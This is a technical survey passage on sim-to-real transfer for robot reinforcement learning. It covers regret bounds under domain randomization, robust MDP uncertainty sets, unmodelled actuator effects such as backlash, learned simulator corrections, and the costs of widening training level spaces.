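No method can improve on $\sqrt H$ in general. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds more often by a small margin $x$. An agent needs about $1/x^2$ attempts to tell them apart. If $x=1/\sqrt H$, that takes the whole episode of $H$ steps, and an agent that chooses the worse action throughout loses $xH=\sqrt H$ in reward. In an episode of 10,000 steps, for example, the margin is one percentage point and the loss is 100 units of reward. Chen and colleagues extend this argument to show that for any policy, even one with memory, there is a set of $M$ environments in which its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$.

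These results describe how the gap grows, but they rarely give a useful number for a particular robot. With $M=100$, $D=10$ and a hidden constant of 1, the second bound falls below the trivial limit of $H$ only when an episode lasts about 2.6 billion steps. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second would take about 20 months to complete such an episode. The results also assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controllers output continuous values such as motor torque. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all known bounds on the gap under domain randomization share this restriction.

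### The probability of training on a similar environment

A range of friction values contains infinitely many environments, and the probability of drawing the real one exactly is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues define a distance between environments and consider those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real system. If $\nu$ is the probability that a random draw is in this neighbourhood, the bound is

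$$\mathrm{Gap}=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H\log(H\mathcal N)}}{\nu}+L\varepsilon\right).$$

Here $d_e$ and $\mathcal N$ measure the complexity of $\mathcal U$. Roughly, $d_e$ is the number of observations that can still surprise an agent that has learned from earlier ones, and $\mathcal N$ is the number of representative environments needed to approximate all of $\mathcal U$. $L$ measures how fast returns change with distance near the real system.

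The bound divides by $\nu$ for the same reason that the earlier bound for revealing levels divides by $\alpha$. A rare group of environments can have large losses without raising the average much. If $C$ is the constructed policy's largest gap in any member of $\mathcal U$, the trained policy's average gap over all draws is at most $C$, so its average gap near the real system is at most $C/\nu$. The term $L\varepsilon$ accounts for the remaining difference between the real system and its neighbours.

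With five independent parameters, each drawn uniformly from a range, and a neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each range,

$$\nu=\left(\tfrac1{10}\right)^5=10^{-5}.$$

The leading term is then 100,000 times as large as it would be if every draw were close to the real system. With two parameters the factor would be 100, and with ten it would be 10 billion. A smaller neighbourhood reduces $L\varepsilon$ but increases the leading term. Halving the neighbourhood's width along all five parameters multiplies that term by 32.

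Suppose $C=10$ and an episode has 1,000 steps. The leading term is 1 million, but no gap can exceed 1,000, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible gap.

The true gap may still be small. The bound allows for nearly all of the policy's losses occurring in the tiny neighbourhood around the real system. If the losses are instead spread evenly over $\mathcal U$, the gap is about 10 everywhere. Since the average gap is at most 10, at most 2% of draws can have a gap of 500 or more, so the policy will probably do well in the real system if that system resembles a typical draw. But the bound can't exclude a large gap, because a neighbourhood with a probability of $10^{-5}$ fits easily within that 2%.

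A second example from Chen and colleagues shows how losses can concentrate in this way. One action gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every environment. Another gives less than 0.25 in all but one environment, where it gives 1. For 1,000 steps, their construction uses 4,005 environments. Taking the second action even once loses more than 0.25 in each of 4,004 environments, over 1,000 in total, and gains at most 500 in the remaining one. The policy with the highest average return therefore never takes it. If the exceptional environment is the real one, the policy loses 500, or half of the available reward, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, $H$.

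Chen and colleagues use this example to show that $\mathcal U$ must be *smooth* near the real system, meaning that similar environments give similar returns. Their formal condition covers only the trained policy's return, which is perfectly smooth here because it is 500 in all 4,005 environments. But the best achievable return jumps from 500 to 1,000. The bound therefore requires both returns to change gradually, as the continuity bound for levels outside $\Theta$ did.

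The factor of $1/\nu$ comes from training for the average. The constructed policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every member of $\mathcal U$, so the minimax regret value over $\mathcal U$ is also at most $C$. A minimax regret policy would therefore have a gap of at most $C$ in the real system, with no division by $\nu$. In the example, this policy would try the second action early to learn its reward. The guarantee still requires the real system to be in $\mathcal U$ and training to find the exceptional environment.

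### Accidents that cannot be undone

All of these bounds contain the diameter $D$, which is finite only if the agent can recover from every state. If a robot can't get up after a fall, $D$ is infinite and the bounds give no limit. If it needs 200 steps to get up, $D$ is at least 200.

Recovery matters because the agent identifies its environment by experimenting. If pressing the wrong button first burns out the lamp for good, the agent needs to know which environment it is in before its first press, so it can't use that press to find out. Whatever it does, in one of the two environments it has at least a 50% chance of losing nearly all the reward.

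Chen and colleagues prove the general case with a starting state that offers $M$ actions. In each environment, a different action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and all the others lead to no reward. Nothing in the starting state shows which environment it is, so the trained policy has to guess. With ten actions and $H = 1{,}000$ steps, its total reward is about 900 less than the optimal policy's on average. The gap can therefore be of order $H$ even when the simulator contains the real system exactly and gives it a 10% share of training.

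A fall breaks the assumption, but does not always cause a large gap. A walking robot may be able to estimate a floor's friction from a few cautious steps before it risks falling. The danger is greatest when the robot has to take the risky action before it can learn anything useful. Simulated tasks often treat a fall as final. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) points out that in Hopper, a standard task with a one-legged robot, a fall ends the episode and the agent earns no more reward.

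### Fitting the simulator to real data

Training on draws closer to the real system increases $\nu$. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a method that records transitions from the real machine before training and fits a distribution over the simulator's parameters to them. They use a normal distribution and choose the mean and spread that make the recorded transitions most likely. The agent then trains on draws from this distribution instead of from broad uniform ranges.

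They prove that with enough data, the fitted distribution puts more than half of its probability within any fixed distance of the true parameters. In the five-parameter example, $\nu$ would rise from $10^{-5}$ to more than 0.5, and the factor of 100,000 would fall below 2.

This result also assumes that the simulator has a correct setting and that the data can identify it. If a robot's feet never slip during recording, many values of friction may fit its data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the estimate then converges to the set of values that fit, so more recordings of the same kind would not single out the true one.

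They also consider what happens when no setting is correct. Let $\Delta$ be the largest *total variation* distance, over all states and actions, between the real next-state probabilities and those of the fitted simulator. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their proof gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathrm{Gap}_{\text{fitted}}(\pi)+2H^2\Delta .$$

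The first term on the right is the return the policy loses in the fitted simulator, and more training can reduce it. The second is a penalty for the simulator's errors. With more data, the penalty approaches a level set by the best approximation the simulator can produce. That level is above zero if no simulator setting is correct.

The factor of $H^2$ makes the penalty large even for small errors. With 1,000 steps and $\Delta=0.001$, the penalty is 2,000, twice the largest possible gap. To keep it below 100, $\Delta$ must be below 0.00005. Total variation also does not measure how far apart two outcomes are. If a deterministic simulator always places a robot's foot 1 mm from where it really lands, $\Delta$ is 1, the same as for an error of a metre. The bound is therefore of little use for most physics simulators, which calculate a single next state.

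Recent work on robots still tends to assume that the real system is among those the simulator can produce. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) formally assumes that the real environment falls within the randomization distribution. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) observes that most sim-to-real research deals, openly or implicitly, with *parametric mismatch*, in which the simulator has roughly the right structure but the wrong parameter values.

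### Balls around a nominal model

A *robust Markov decision process* describes uncertainty without physical parameters. It includes every model of the dynamics within a chosen distance, or *radius*, of one *nominal* model. This set is called a *ball*, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates active research on these problems to the mid-2000s.

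The resulting guarantee is a lower bound on the policy's return in the real system, provided that the system is in the ball. A larger radius makes the ball more likely to contain the system but usually lowers the guaranteed return. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) leave the choice of radius to the user and state that they do not claim that a ball around an estimated model covers the true one.

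Most methods assume *rectangularity*, which lets an adversary choose the next-state probabilities separately for every state and action. This makes the worst case easier to calculate, because the adversary's choice at each step is a separate problem:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal B(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim q}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Here $\mathcal B(s,a)$ is the ball for state $s$ and action $a$, $Q(s,a)$ is the worst-case return after taking $a$ in $s$, and $V(s')$ is the worst-case return from the next state $s'$.

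Physical parameters are not rectangular, since one friction coefficient affects many states at once. The smallest rectangular set that contains both lamp environments also contains one where neither button works, because the adversary can combine the left button from environment 2 with the right button from environment 1. Every policy therefore has a worst-case return of 0. Memory doesn't help, because under rectangularity some policy that looks only at the current state does as well in the worst case as any policy with memory (Kim and Sreenath, 2026, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*).

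The choice of distance determines which new events a ball can contain. Suppose the nominal model says that at the next step a walking robot will be upright with probability 0.9, stumbling with probability 0.1 and fallen with probability 0. The real probabilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. A common measure of the difference between a distribution $q$ and the nominal distribution $p$ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

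$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

The term for a fall is $0.01\log(0.01/0)$, which is infinite, so no ball with a finite radius contains the real robot. The same is true of any event the nominal model gives zero probability.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose the three states are at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. Turning the nominal distribution into the real one means moving 0.01 of probability from stumbling to fallen, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. Any ball with at least that radius contains the real distribution. The table includes three other measures. The chi-square divergence, like KL, compares the two distributions by their ratio.

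| Measure of distance | Radius needed to include the real robot |
| --- | --- |
| KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | No finite radius is enough |
| Chi-square divergence | No finite radius is enough |
| Total variation | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein | 0.02 |
| Reversed KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | About 0.011 |

Huang and colleagues caution that equal radii under different measures may not describe comparable changes. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the order of the two distributions matters, as the last row shows. The reversed divergence multiplies the logarithm by the nominal probability, so an event with zero nominal probability adds nothing to the sum.

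Increasing the radius of an ordinary KL ball does not add outcomes that have zero probability in the nominal model. Suppose the future return is 100 if the robot stays upright, 80 if it stumbles and 0 if it falls, and the nominal model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The nominal average is 98. With a KL ball, the adversary can do no worse than make stumbling certain, so the average never falls below 80. With a Wasserstein ball of radius 1, it can reduce the average to about 63 by moving probability to the fall. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove that once the KL radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, the robust problem reduces to planning for the worst path that the nominal model allows. In the robot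 example, this radius is about 2.3.

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) compares the two kinds of ball in a five-state problem with a cliff, where the nominal model gives the catastrophic state zero probability. The KL adversary barely changed the estimated return, while the worst case under the Wasserstein adversary was two orders of magnitude lower. Combining the two distances can lose the Wasserstein ball's advantage. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence, and proves that the resulting ball contains only outcomes already present in the data. Any distribution that gives probability to an outcome outside the data has infinite KL divergence, so the sum is infinite however small the weight on the KL term.

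This restriction is especially severe for a deterministic simulator. If the nominal model gives one next state a probability of 1, a KL ball of any finite radius contains only the nominal model. Kim and Sreenath combine a KL ball with a collection of simulators that have different physical parameters. The collection supplies several possible next states, and the method gives more weight to the harmful ones. The exact worst case over such a ball still only reweights next states that some simulator in the collection can produce, so the choice of parameters limits the result.

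Herremans and colleagues use a Wasserstein-type ball instead. While the agent plans, an adversary shifts each predicted next state a limited distance towards states with lower predicted returns. In simulated tests, including Hopper with a changed torso mass or floor friction, this reduced the loss in performance without further training. In Hopper, increasing the radius helped up to a point, but performance declined at the largest radius tested.

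A Wasserstein ball can include a fall to which the nominal model gives zero probability, but only if "fallen" is one of the model's states. If the model includes a robot's joint angles and speeds but not the temperature of its motors, the adversary can't move any probability to an overheated motor. It can imitate some of the consequences, such as a leg that moves less than expected, but under rectangularity its choice can depend only on the current joint angles, speeds and action. A real motor that overheats stays weak until it cools, so the robot's next movement depends on what it did minutes earlier. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* shows that when a simulator's state leaves out part of the real one, correcting the simulator requires a record of past states and actions.

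## Physical effects that simulator parameters cannot represent

Most robot simulators leave out many physical effects, such as motor overheating. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists actuation, contact and soft terrain among the main reasons simulated walking differs from real walking. Domain randomization varies the parameters in a simulator's equations, but modeling effects like these often requires additional equations.

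### What randomization varies on one robot

TOCABI is a humanoid robot, 180 cm tall, that weighs about 100 kg. Its motors drive the joints through gears with a ratio of 100 to 1, which makes the torque at the joint hard to predict. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained walking policies for it in simulation. Their version of domain randomization varied these quantities, among others:

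| Quantity | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Ground friction | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Mass of each body part | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Centre of mass of each part | Up to 3 cm either way |
| Motor strength | 0.8 to 1.2 times the default |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 10 ms |

Each parameter is a *scalar*, a single number in the simulator's equations. No setting of these numbers can simulate a flexing leg or play between gear teeth. Cha and colleagues also mention gears whose response depends on whether the load is rising or falling, and motors whose torque varies with the rotor's position. Some simulators have a parameter for ground softness but don't let the user change it during training.

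The equations show what randomization can and cannot do. A rigid-body simulator calculates the joint accelerations $\ddot q$ from

$$M\ddot q+C+G+\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{motor}},$$

where $M$ describes the robot's masses, $C$ the forces due to its motion, $G$ gravity, and the last two terms the torques from the ground and the motors. Suppose that changing the parameters from their defaults to $p$ changes each term by some amount $\Delta$. Moving all the changes to the right-hand side leaves the default simulator with one extra torque:

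$$\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;p)=\Delta_{\text{motor}}-\Delta_M\ddot q-\Delta_C-\Delta_G-\Delta_{\text{contact}}.$$

Randomization varies $p$ but not the formula for the extra torque, which is fixed in the simulator's code. If the real robot's extra torque does not follow that formula for any $p$, the robot is outside the level space, and the sim-to-real bounds that assume it is inside do not apply.

### Why friction cannot produce backlash

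*Backlash* is the play between gear teeth. When a motor reverses, it turns through a small gap before the teeth meet again, and until then it exerts no torque on the joint.

If a simulator doesn't model backlash, the play between gear teeth, varying joint friction cannot reproduce it. Such a simulator uses one variable for both the motor's angle and the joint's angle, so when the motor is locked, pushing the robot's foot doesn't move the leg. A wider friction range adds joints that are easier or harder to turn, but the leg still can't move while the motor is locked. If the real gears have 1° of play, the same push swings the leg freely through that 1°, which moves the foot of an 80 cm leg by about 1.4 cm.

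A delay comes closer to representing backlash, because backlash also makes the joint respond late, but a single delay value cannot match every case. A motor that turns the joint at 20° per second crosses a 1° gap in 50 ms, but at 5° per second it needs 200 ms. If the motor keeps pushing in the same direction, backlash causes no delay.

In *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026), a simulator without backlash overestimated the measured ground clearance of the robot's front feet. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies for a small humanoid were brittle on the real robot when the simulator left out backlash and flexible joints. With both included, the robot lifted its feet and stepped earlier after a push, although this comparison was only qualitative.

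Once a simulator models backlash, the width of the gap becomes one more scalar to randomize. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a test bench that imitates a vehicle's powertrain. The developers randomized the gap up to 7.5 mm, then ran five policies on the real bench without further training, at gaps of 5 and 7.5 mm, both within the randomized range. Because they knew that backlash mattered, they could bring a shift that would otherwise have been outside the level space into it.

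### Automatic widening and the Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI's robot hand from 2019 is the best-known attempt to get transfer from very wide parameter ranges. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained it entirely in simulation with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single environment, calibrated on the real hand.
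2. Pick one parameter and set it to the upper or lower limit of its current range. Draw all the others from their ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it achieves. Average the results once there are 240 for that limit.
4. If the average is at least 20 goals, move the limit outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, move it inwards.

They tested policies on the real hand in two tasks, with ten trials per policy. In one task the hand turned a block to a series of target orientations. In the other it manipulated a Rubik's Cube, and each goal was to rotate one face or flip the whole cube. A trial ended when the hand achieved 50 goals, dropped the object or ran out of time. The hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one, and a full scramble took 43 goals.

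| Training | Block: average goals | Cube: average goals | At least half a scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, about two weeks | 13.3 | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, longer run | 16.0 | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, longest run | 32.0 | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The best cube policy completed two full scrambles and came one goal short of a third. It relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. When the policy had to get these angles from cameras instead, it averaged 12.8 goals and never completed a full scramble.

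The first two rows are a fair comparison because both kinds of training used the same network, time and computing power. The longer runs had wider ranges but also much more training, so the table does not show how much of their improvement came from the ranges.

Besides widening the parameter ranges, Akkaya and colleagues wrote a separate model of backlash and randomized its two parameters. The simulated fingers also bent differently from the real ones, so they added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger and recalibrated the hand. In a simplified cube task with ten trials per policy, these changes to the hand raised the average from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. The test changed the structure and the calibration together, so it does not separate their effects.

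For whatever was still missing, they added a *random network adversary*. This is a neural network with random weights that reads the positions of the fingertips and the cube and outputs an action of its own. The simulated hand then carries out the mixture

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the adversary's influence. The adversary also pushes and twists the pieces of the cube. Its weights change at the start of every episode and then stay fixed, so within an episode it responds to the same situation in the same way, as a physical defect might.

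In transfer between simulators, random networks worked better than adversaries trained to make the policy fail. Akkaya and colleagues believe that diversity matters more for transfer than the adversary's strength. ADR adjusted the adversary's influence along with the other ranges, so the trials on the real hand do not show how much the adversary contributed.

### Random forces

*Crossing The Gap* (2020) tests such disturbances more directly with *random force injection*, which leaves the simulator's parameters fixed and adds a random force to each joint or other degree of freedom at every time step. The developer sets only 7 to 13 ranges, depending on the task, and needs no recordings from the real robot. But the random forces average to zero, whereas a bent part or a stiff cable pulls the same way every time the robot is in the same posture.

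Cha and colleagues make the disturbance depend on the robot's state. At the start of each episode, they draw random weights for a small network that adds a torque of up to 50 N·m at each joint. Because the network's output varies with posture and speed, its torques can resemble those of a spring or an uneven motor. The network produces no torque when its inputs are zero, and half of the simulated robots train without it so that the policy also learns a normal gait.

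In one simulated test, every joint had an added spring, which no policy had encountered in training, and the commanded speed was 0.8 m/s. Policies trained with parameter randomization averaged 0.00 m/s, those trained with an extended form of random force injection 0.06 m/s, and those trained with random networks 0.36 m/s.

They then ran the three kinds of policy on the real TOCABI. On an uneven and slippery laboratory floor, all three followed commands about equally well. On a 6 cm thick gym mat, every policy trained with parameter randomization fell. Some policies trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly. All the policies trained with random networks crossed it. The random-network training did not vary friction or mass, so on this robot the added torques replaced most of the usual randomization.

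These torques still cannot fully reproduce backlash, because its effect depends partly on which side of the gap the teeth last touched, and the network's only inputs are the current state and the last command. The torques are also limited to 50 N·m, and a developer without real data cannot know whether that limit is large enough.

### Actuator models fitted to real data

A developer who has recordings from the robot can replace the faulty part of the simulator with a model trained on them. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a spring between each motor and its joint. A small network was trained to predict the torque at a joint from its current speed and position error and from the same measurements at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. The simulator used the network for the joints and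 ordinary physics for the rest of the body.

The training data took less than four minutes to collect, because all 12 joints were recorded at once, 400 times a second. The robot made stepping movements while people pushed it. On data held back from training, the network's typical error was 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for a model that assumes the motor delivers any requested torque instantly.

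Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with the ideal motor and with a hand-written motor model that they had tuned for more than a week. All training used 30 versions of the robot with randomly varied masses, centres of mass and joint positions. On the real robot, policies trained with either of these motor models could not take a single step without falling. The policies trained with the learned model walked reliably, and one ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than the robot's previous record.

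The learned model adds delays, springiness and the behaviour of the motor's internal controller, all of which the ideal motor lacks. It needs torque measurements, which many robots cannot provide. It also treats each joint separately, so it would miss interactions between hydraulic joints that share a pressure supply. Its input covers only 0.02 seconds of history, which is too short to show that a motor has been heating up for ten minutes. The learned model also leaves the simulated ground unchanged, so the ground remained perfectly hard.

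*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fit an actuator model without torque sensors. The method records a joint's commanded and actual motion, then adjusts the model until the simulated joint's motion matches the recording. On new recordings, the average position error was 7.54 milliradians, about half that of a model built from torque measurements on a test stand. Over ten runs, a robot trained with the fitted model walked 46% farther and turned off course 75% less than one trained with default motor settings. This experiment did not compare the fitted model with randomization.

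*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) both randomizes the simulator and uses an actuator network like ANYmal's for a four-legged Unitree Go1. Before the network was added, the policies had considerable trouble on the real robot.

### Corrections learned from whole-body motion

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, correct the simulator as a whole, without first deciding which part is wrong. They train a policy in simulation, run it on the real robot and record the motion. They then train a second network, $\pi^\Delta$, that adjusts each action so that the simulated robot ends up where the real one did:

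$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

For example, if the real robot's legs are weaker than the simulated ones, $\pi^\Delta$ learns to weaken the leg commands. The original policy then continues training in the corrected simulator, and the real robot runs the resulting policy without $\pi^\Delta$.

In a test between two simulators, a learned correction reduced position error much more than parameter fitting did. Gao and colleagues recorded a humanoid in one simulator and replayed its actions in another. After one second, the average position error was 80.8 mm. Fitting the body's mass, its centre of mass and the motor gains reduced the error only to 77.6 mm, while the learned correction reduced it to 37.9 mm.

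On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, policies trained with the learned correction had lower average position errors than the earlier policies, which had trained with basic domain randomization. The error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that was not in the recordings. The corrected policies also had extra training, so these two results alone do not prove that the correction caused the whole improvement. In a separate test between simulators, however, extra training with random noise on the actions helped less than the learned correction did.

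The main drawback is the amount of real data needed. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded motions, and two robots broke during data collection when their motors overheated. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings and a motion-capture system.

An ankle correction can change the motion only in ways that some ankle command could, so it cannot make the floor sink. Because its only inputs are the current state and action, it also cannot track a gap in the gears. It is unreliable in situations far from the recorded ones. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) replaces more of the simulator by adapting a learned model of the robot's dynamics to real recordings and retraining the policy in that model.

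Random disturbances widen the set of training levels in many directions, most of which don't match the real robot. A fitted actuator model or learned correction instead moves the set closer to one particular robot as it behaved during the recordings. If that robot's gears wear, the developer needs new recordings or some randomization around the corrected simulator.

### Why policies often transfer anyway

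Many policies trained in simulation work on real robots, even though every simulator is wrong in some way. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that a four-legged Laikago robot walked with several gaits and at several speeds after training without randomized dynamics. Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies on the ANYmal robot for more than three months, during which it gained about 2 kg of equipment and a new drive with a spring three times as stiff.

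Feedback explains much of this. Suppose a robot leans $x_t$ centimetres to one side at step $t$, its policy removes a fraction $k$ of the lean at every step, and some unmodelled effect adds $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-k)\,x_t+w_t .$$

If $k=0.8$ and the effect never adds more than 1 cm per step, the lean eventually stays within $1/0.8=1.25$ cm, whatever the cause. The policy cannot distinguish between a bent part, a dragging cable and a push of the same size, so it needs training on only one of them.

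This works only if the correction takes effect in time. Suppose play in the joints delays each correction by two steps, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t-0.8\,x_{t-2}$. A lean of 10 cm then becomes a lean of 15.6 cm to the other side, and later one of 21.5 cm to the original side. The policy that was stable in the simulator now makes the robot sway increasingly far. Policies that failed on the ANYmal robot made its legs shake violently, and Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that unmodelled delays were the cause.

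Feedback can also fail if the effect grows with the error. On a soft floor, leaning puts more weight on one foot, which sinks and increases the lean. If each centimetre of lean adds another 0.9 cm per step and the policy removes only 0.8 cm, the lean grows until the robot falls. TOCABI's policies had both feedback and memory, but with parameter randomization they worked only on the laboratory floor and not on the mat.

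Memory helps a policy handle effects that last. In 10,000 simulated trials by Akkaya and colleagues, the Rubik's Cube hand took about 1.6 seconds longer to flip the cube the first time than on later flips, which took about 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, it slowed down again, which suggests that it had been learning how its particular hand and cube behaved. When they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, although the hand never did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

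Memory can also worsen the policy's performance. When Akkaya and colleagues changed the simulated physics partway through a trial but left the policy's memory intact, it failed more often than when they erased the memory, probably because the memory still reflected the old physics. Backlash could cause a similar problem, because it comes and goes each time the motor reverses. A policy trained only on constant delays and weak motors may respond to a lagging joint as if its motor were weak and command more torque, which makes the gear teeth hit harder when the gap closes.

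## What a wider range of levels costs

A developer who can't tell which effects matter might widen every parameter range and add every object the simulator supports. The larger level space is more likely to contain the deployment level, but some of the added levels are unsolvable or trivial, and together they leave fewer training episodes for the levels that matter. More computing power can offset both problems. If the agent can't tell which level it is in, two other problems remain however long training lasts. The added levels may contain cues that contradict the target task, and they may make the agent more cautious than the deployment level requires.

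### Levels that teach nothing

Training usually makes this kind of agent more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher return than predicted, and less likely to repeat those that led to a lower one. If walls cut off the goal, every attempt returns 0, and once the predicted return is also 0, the agent has no difference to learn from. The same is true of a level that the agent always solves equally well. If only one level in ten produces varied returns, the agent needs about ten times as many episodes to get the same amount of useful experience.

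Costales and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*, studied a related problem, in which most parameter settings produce nearly the same level. In one of their tasks, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal. They made the goal's row depend on the sum of 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, scaled to the height of the grid. The goal can still be in any row, but about three-quarters of random settings give a sum between −4 and 4, and only one in 282 billion gives 24. This encoding has far more settings than the original but produces no new levels. Random edits help little, because changing one number often leaves the goal in the same row.

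Their method, DIVA, searches for varied levels before the agent starts training. The developer chooses some measurable features, such as the total amount of turning in a race track, and supplies sample values from the kind of level that the agent should handle. The search then works as follows:

1. Divide the possible feature values into cells, which form a grid called an archive.
2. Generate random levels, measure their features and store each level in the matching cell.
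3. Change a stored level at random and measure the result. Keep it if its cell is empty or if it beats the level already there on a chosen objective.
4. Concentrate the search on feature values like those in the samples.

The agent then trains on levels from the archive, drawn at roughly the frequencies estimated from the samples. The search takes little compute because it measures the levels without running the agent in them. ACCEL and robust PLR have to run the agent in every new level to score it, so Costales and Nikolaidis gave them about 2.4 to 4 times as many extra simulation steps as DIVA's search used. DIVA still outperformed both methods, as well as domain randomization, in the grid task, a racing game and a chemistry puzzle. In the puzzle, ACCEL and robust PLR trained on about as many distinct parameter settings as DIVA did, but their settings produced much less varied levels. DIVA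 still outperformed them in the puzzle when it had five sample values instead of the usual 100.

Costales and Nikolaidis designed these awkward encodings themselves, because published simulators usually come with convenient ones. Their results show that a search can overcome the problem, but not how common it is. The levels a search keeps also depend on which features its archive records. If an archive for the mouse's maze recorded only the number of walls and the distance to the cheese, it might not keep any level where the dish is apart from the cheese.

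### Less practice where it matters

Even if every level is solvable and distinct, adding levels reduces the share of training that each one gets. Suppose a robot will work on floors with a friction coefficient between 0.6 and 0.8. If training draws the coefficient uniformly from 0.5 to 1.0, 40% of episodes fall in that interval, but if it draws from 0.1 to 2.1, only 10% do. If the developer widens three independent parameters in the same way, the share of episodes in which all three have values the robot will encounter falls from 6.4% to 0.1%.

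*Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range containing the true value helps little if almost no probability lies near it. This probability is the $\nu$ in the denominator of Chen and colleagues' bound. The practical loss may be smaller than these shares suggest, because much of what a robot learns about balance at a friction of 1.5 also helps at 0.7. Dilution does the most harm when the relevant levels require different behaviour from the rest, as in the mazes where the dish and the cheese are apart.

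A teacher can counteract dilution by replaying selected levels, but UED teachers select levels by estimated regret, not by how closely they resemble deployment. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the group behind the DRED method described below, gives the extreme example of a robot simulator that accepts any configuration file written in YAML, a common text format for settings. Its level space would be the set of all such files, which no search could cover without prior knowledge of which files are relevant.

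### Cues that contradict the target task

Suppose an agent is looking for the exit of a cave and comes to a fork, with moss on one side and lava on the other. It has time to explore only one branch. In the caves where it will work, the exit is on the mossy side nine times out of ten. The simulator can also generate reversed caves, where the exit is on the mossy side only one time in ten. If reversed caves make up a fraction $r$ of training, the probability that the exit is on the mossy side is

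$$0.9(1-r)+0.1r=0.9-0.8r .$$

At $r=0.5$ the moss provides no information, and above that an agent trained for average return learns to avoid it. The two rules conflict because the fork looks the same in both kinds of cave. If the walls were a different colour in each kind, the agent could learn both rules.

Minimax regret has this problem even without reversed caves. The exit is on the lava side in 10% of the target caves, and an agent that always follows the moss fails in all of them. As in the T-mazes, choosing at random gives the lowest worst-case regret, because worst-case regret doesn't depend on how often each level occurs. The agent then finds the exit in 50% of the target caves instead of 90%.

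*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) tests a larger version of this task in 15-by-15 mazes. The agent sees two tiles to each side and four ahead. It earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for getting there faster, and stepping on lava ends the episode with no reward. In the target levels, called *in-context*, moss is more common near the goal and lava is more common far from it. The simulator can also place the tiles in any other arrangement, and most of those levels are *out-of-context*. The developer has 512 in-context sample levels but no formula for producing more.

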